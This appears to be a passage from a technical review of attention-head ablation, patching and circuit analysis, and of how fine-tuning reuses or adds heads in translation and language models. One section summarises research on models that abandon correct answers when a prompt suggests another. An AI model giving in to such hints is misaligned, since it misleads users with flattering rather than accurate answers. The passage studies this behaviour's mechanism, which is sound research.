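Where the code zeroes a head's output can matter even more. A layer mixes the outputs of its heads through a shared matrix, so zeroing the positions assigned to one head after that step removes parts of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with correct masking on a copying task. The head effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the top five heads were completely different.

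### Redundant heads and masking in groups

No choice of replacement solves the problem of redundancy. Suppose that heads A and B both tell "a" that "apple" begins with a vowel, and that either is enough. Head C has nothing to do with articles. The COMET scores, again invented, could be:

| Heads masked | Clean text | Noisy text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 78 | 1 |
| A, B or C alone | 79 | 78 | 1 |
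| A and C | 79 | 78 | 1 |
| A and B | 79 | 74 | 5 |

Masked alone, A and B look as unimportant as C. Only masking them together shows that they prevent a loss of four points.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model continue with "Mary". Masking all three changed the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Masking all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

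To find such backups, Gong and colleagues mask the known heads, then measure how much this increases the effect of masking each remaining head. In the invented example, masking B has no effect while A is working but lowers the score by four points once A is masked. Masking C has no effect in either case. In GPT-2, this method separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for masking heads one at a time. The AUC was only about 0.40 when they started from other sets of three heads whose masking did similar damage, so the eight heads are backups for the known heads specifically.

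The same procedure could start from the robustness heads in a translation encoder, measuring the effect as how much the gap between clean and noisy scores grows. If other heads became important once the robustness heads were masked, measuring concentration one head at a time would have missed them.

However, the method needs a starting set, and masking heads one at a time would not identify A or B. Masking random groups of heads can identify both. If each head has a 50% chance of being masked, B is also masked in half of the cases where A is masked. The average gap is then 3 when A is masked and 1 when it is not, so A has an effect of 2. B has the same effect, and C has none.

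This calculation assumes that masking the other heads does no harm. Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of a translation model's heads before quality fell sharply, even though they chose the least important ones. If each head has a 20% chance of being masked, the effect of A shrinks to 0.8, and distinguishing it from chance takes many more runs.

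## What fine-tuning changes in a model's attention heads

Masking shows which heads a finished model needs, but finding out how they became important requires comparing versions of the same model that were trained differently.

### Training on corrupted data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) made such a comparison for training data with errors. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: judging whether Yelp reviews are positive, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French. Each model trained on clean data and, separately, on versions in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples had one kind of corruption:

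- Typos in about 10% of the input words.
- Grammatical errors, such as "is" for "are" or "a" for "an", in about 15% of the input words.
- Wrong labels. A positive review counts as negative, for instance, or the French translation belongs to an unrelated sentence.

Typos and grammatical errors leave the target intact, so the model learns to produce the right output from faulty input, as in the noise fine-tuning of Issam and colleagues. A wrong label teaches it to produce the wrong output from good input. The BLEU scores for translation, with 40% of the examples corrupted, reflect this difference:

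| Model | Clean data | Typos | Grammatical errors | Wrong translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.08 | 4.79 | 5.00 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 44.80 | 44.48 | 44.18 | 42.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.95 | 52.04 | 52.66 | 50.37 |

Because the test sentences had no errors, the scores show that training on noisy input does little harm to translations of clean text, but they don't show whether it made the models more robust.

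The study compared attention in the clean-trained and noise-trained models by giving both the same sentences. If a head's weights from one token are a in the clean-trained model and ã in the noise-trained model, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ a log(a/ã), which is zero if the weights are the same. For each layer, the study averaged this divergence over all tokens, heads and test sentences. It also computed the rank correlation between the two models' weights for the tokens that get the most attention.

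Suppose the weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the clean-trained model. If the other model's weights are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.02 and the rank correlation is 1, because the order is the same. If its weights are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.06 and the rank correlation is 0.5, because the first two tokens have switched places.

The measured changes in attention were very small and fell mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2, and in the early to middle layers of Llama-2. Wrong labels generally changed attention more than input errors did. The vectors usually differed most in the later layers, and the study infers that noise mainly alters what the feed-forward networks do. But a head can change through its value and output matrices while its attention weights stay the same, and the study trained those matrices too.

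### What an average over heads hides

Averages can stay stable even when a few heads change a lot. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, so a layer's average divergence is 0.01 whether one head has a divergence of 0.32 and the others have zero, or every head has a divergence of 0.01. The effective number of changed heads, calculated the same way as for repair effects, is 1 in the first case and 32 in the second.

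Averaging over tokens dilutes the result further. If a head changes its attention only at the wrong word of a 25-word sentence, the average is a twenty-fifth of the change at that word. This study could not have detected such a head, because its test sentences had no wrong words. Reporting each head's divergence separately, at the noisy word and at the clean word in its place, would solve both problems. But divergence measures only how much a head changed, so this would still not show how much the head repairs.

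### A circuit for tracking objects

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared individual heads on entity tracking, which means remembering what a text has said about each thing in it. A prompt lists seven objects and their boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gave the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, an unrelated task, reached 82%.

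The researchers looked for a circuit, a set of components that can do the task without the rest of the model. They used path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another:

1. Run the original prompt and a second prompt with different objects and boxes.
2. Replace what one head contributes directly to the final output with its contribution from the second prompt. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the head's score is (0.45 − 0.60) / 0.60 = −0.25.
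3. Keep the heads with the most negative scores.
4. Search in the same way for heads that send information to the ones already found, and continue backwards through the network.

This gave 90 heads in four groups, counting a head once for each position in the text where it works. Removing those that added less than 1% left 72. The circuit finds the object by its position in the list. Some heads detect that position, others pass it to the end of the prompt, and the last group, the "value fetchers", uses it to retrieve the object. The groups had the same roles in the fine-tuned models.

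Prakash and colleagues tested whether those models use the same circuit by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output. Vicuna-7B is another version of Llama-7B, fine-tuned on conversations.

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy with Llama's circuit only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
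| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.02 or less. The original circuit is 7 points more accurate in Goat than in Llama, so the same heads perform the task better after fine-tuning. The full model gained 16 points, so the other 9 points depend on additional heads.

When the researchers searched Goat from scratch, they found a circuit of 175 heads. They describe it as roughly a superset of Llama's circuit, though it contains only 54 of that circuit's 72 heads. They conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit.

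Most of these components may not be new. Path patching does not determine how many heads to keep, and the researchers started with 200 in Goat but only 90 in Llama, so part of the difference in circuit size comes from that choice. When they tested the 175-head circuit in Llama, it scored 0.77, above the 0.66 of Llama's own circuit. Many of the added heads were therefore probably useful before fine-tuning.

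### Swapping activations and swapping weights

Prakash and colleagues then introduced cross-model activation patching to find out where the gain comes from. They ran Goat on a prompt, saved the outputs of a group of heads, and inserted them into Llama while it processed the same prompt. Inserting the outputs of the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and inserting those of the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially. The same happened with FLoat. The transfer might have failed, because fine-tuning could have changed the format in which heads pass on information.

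However, a head's output depends on the layers before it. Suppose fine-tuning changes only an early head, which now finds the right position 82% of the time instead of 66%, and a later head retrieves the object at that position. Inserting the later head's output from the fine-tuned model would then raise the base model's accuracy to 82%, even though fine-tuning did not change that head. The experiment shows that the gain passes through the value fetchers, but it may originate earlier in the model.

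Copying a head's weights instead of its output tests whether the head itself changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats these as different tests, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that the two can give very different results. They studied language models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, restoring the outputs of eight heads to their values without the hint reversed 69–92% of these switches.

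Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a chat-tuned version barely changed how often it followed the hint. But swapping attention patterns had a large effect. Gupta and colleagues swapped them in six middle layers between two successive training checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B, and between two of OLMo-2-7B. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

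In the final controls, swapping random sets of six layers moved the effect by less than 30%. These controls excluded the layer with Tulu's most important output head because earlier random sets that included it had moved the effect by 63–74%. Each swap replaced the patterns of all heads in a layer, so the swaps do not show whether a few heads account for the change.

### Evidence that training reuses heads

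The same study fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no hints. In chat format, the model then gave in to hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Restoring eight heads previously identified in a different chat version of Llama reversed 54–73% of the switches. Brief training can therefore bring existing heads into use in a new setting.

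Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained models to answer from the prompt when it contradicts a memorised fact. They masked each head one at a time, in the starting model and in each trained version, and listed the eight with the largest effects for each model. In a Qwen model with 336 heads, the lists before and after training shared seven or eight heads. Two random lists of eight would share about 0.2 heads on average. The eight most important heads for recalling memorised facts were not on these lists, so the overlap is not due to heads that matter for every task.

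Some of the training methods hardly changed the model's behaviour, so it is unsurprising that the list of heads stayed stable under them. But the list also stayed almost the same under the most effective method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On one set of questions, this method raised the share of answers that followed the prompt rather than memory from 59% to 96%. In a larger Qwen model, the share rose from 36% to 96%, and all eight heads stayed the same.

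Fine-tuning could change how concentrated the contributions are without changing the list of heads. For example, the list would be the same if the top head went from contributing slightly more than the others to contributing ten times as much.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, for which Gong and colleagues found backup heads, amplified the model's existing mechanism for the task. Fine-tuning on corrupted data changed that mechanism only locally.

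### Evidence for new routes

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies often use tasks the model can already do. They chose arithmetic tasks on which Pythia-1.4B did badly. On number sequences, for example, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 15.7% to as much as 94.6%. They used gradients to score the connections between components and kept the top 5% as the circuit. During training, the connections changed two to three times as much as the components. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing connections.

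Part of this difference follows from how circuits are built. A head remains in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so training could replace nine of a head's ten connections without changing which heads are in the circuit. Even if the finding is correct, the model may be reusing the same heads, with information passing between them by different routes.

*Thinking Sparks!* gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning activates new heads. About two-thirds of the heads in the original circuit stayed active after distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and many others became active. When a Qwen model was trained on written solutions to maths problems, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most of the new heads stayed until the end.

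New heads that join the circuit do not necessarily help. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, masking them lowered accuracy on the AIME maths contest from 30.0% to 26.6% for the 2024 problems and from 26.6% to 16.6% for the 2025 problems. Each year's contest has 30 problems, so the first drop is a single problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, masking them raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3% for 2024 and from 43.3% to 46.6% for 2025.

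The comparison also used different texts for the original model and the reasoning model. Each model's clean input was an answer in its own style, and its corrupted input was an answer in the other model's style. Some heads may therefore count as new because they support a different style of writing.

### Strengthening or building

Counts of new heads are unreliable in all of these studies because a head is included in a circuit only if its effect exceeds a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 1, a head whose effect grows from 0.9 to 1.1 counts as new, while one whose effect grows from 2 to 10 does not. Comparing each head's effect before and after fine-tuning would be more informative than comparing lists of heads.

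The evidence better supports reuse of existing heads. Gupta and Gupta show that behaviour can improve greatly without a change in which heads matter most, and the original circuit of Prakash and colleagues still accounts for most of the performance in the fine-tuned models. Additional heads seem to join the circuit, but at least in Llama, many of them were probably useful before fine-tuning.

Strengthening is also the more likely explanation for the translation models. Before any training on errors, a wrong article lowered their scores by only about one COMET point, and the noise fine-tuning lasted at most 5,000 steps. But strengthening need not concentrate the work in a few heads, and the larger circuit in Goat suggests, if anything, that fine-tuning spread it over more. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, also warn that mechanisms located in a model's current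 weights are a poor guide to later updates, so the base encoder's robustness heads may not be the ones that training improves.

### Swapping heads between translation encoders

Swaps could test this directly in the models of Issam and colleagues. Because the decoder stayed frozen, all three versions of a model have the same one, and it can read the vectors of any of the encoders. The clean-finetuned encoder is a better recipient than the base encoder, since it has had the same extra training on parliamentary speeches as the noise-finetuned one. The experiment would be:

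1. Run the noise-finetuned encoder on "She bought a apple" and save the outputs of the chosen heads. Do the same for "She bought an apple".
2. Run the clean-finetuned encoder on both sentences, inserting the saved outputs for each.
3. Translate both, and measure the gap between clean and noisy scores over the whole test set.
4. Repeat with random heads from the same layers.

If g is the gap, the heads carry this share of the added robustness:

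(g without swap − g with swap) / (g without swap − g of the noise-finetuned model)

Fine-tuning adds 3.72 points of robustness to the Morpheus errors for M2M100. If inserting the outputs of five heads narrowed the gap by 2.79 points, those heads would account for 75% of the added robustness. The added repair would be widely spread if it took a hundred heads to narrow the gap by the same amount.

Repeating the swap with weights would help to show where training made the difference:

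| Inserting the outputs | Inserting the weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the gap | Closes the gap | Training improved these heads |
| Closes the gap | Has little effect | The heads pass on an improvement from earlier layers |
| Has little effect | Has little effect | The improvement takes another route, or needs more heads |

A copied head may also fail because its input vectors come from layers it was not trained with, so a failed weight transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one.

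Inserting a head's output from the noise-finetuned encoder into the clean-finetuned one can also find redundant heads, which masking one head at a time misses. If either of two heads is enough to repair an article, inserting the output of either one repairs it. If the repair needs both heads, inserting one has no effect, but replacing one in the noise-finetuned encoder with its clean-finetuned counterpart undoes the repair. Detecting both cases therefore requires swapping in both directions.

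Issam et al. do not report such a swap. Prakash et al. and Gupta et al. worked with decoder-only language models and did not test input errors.
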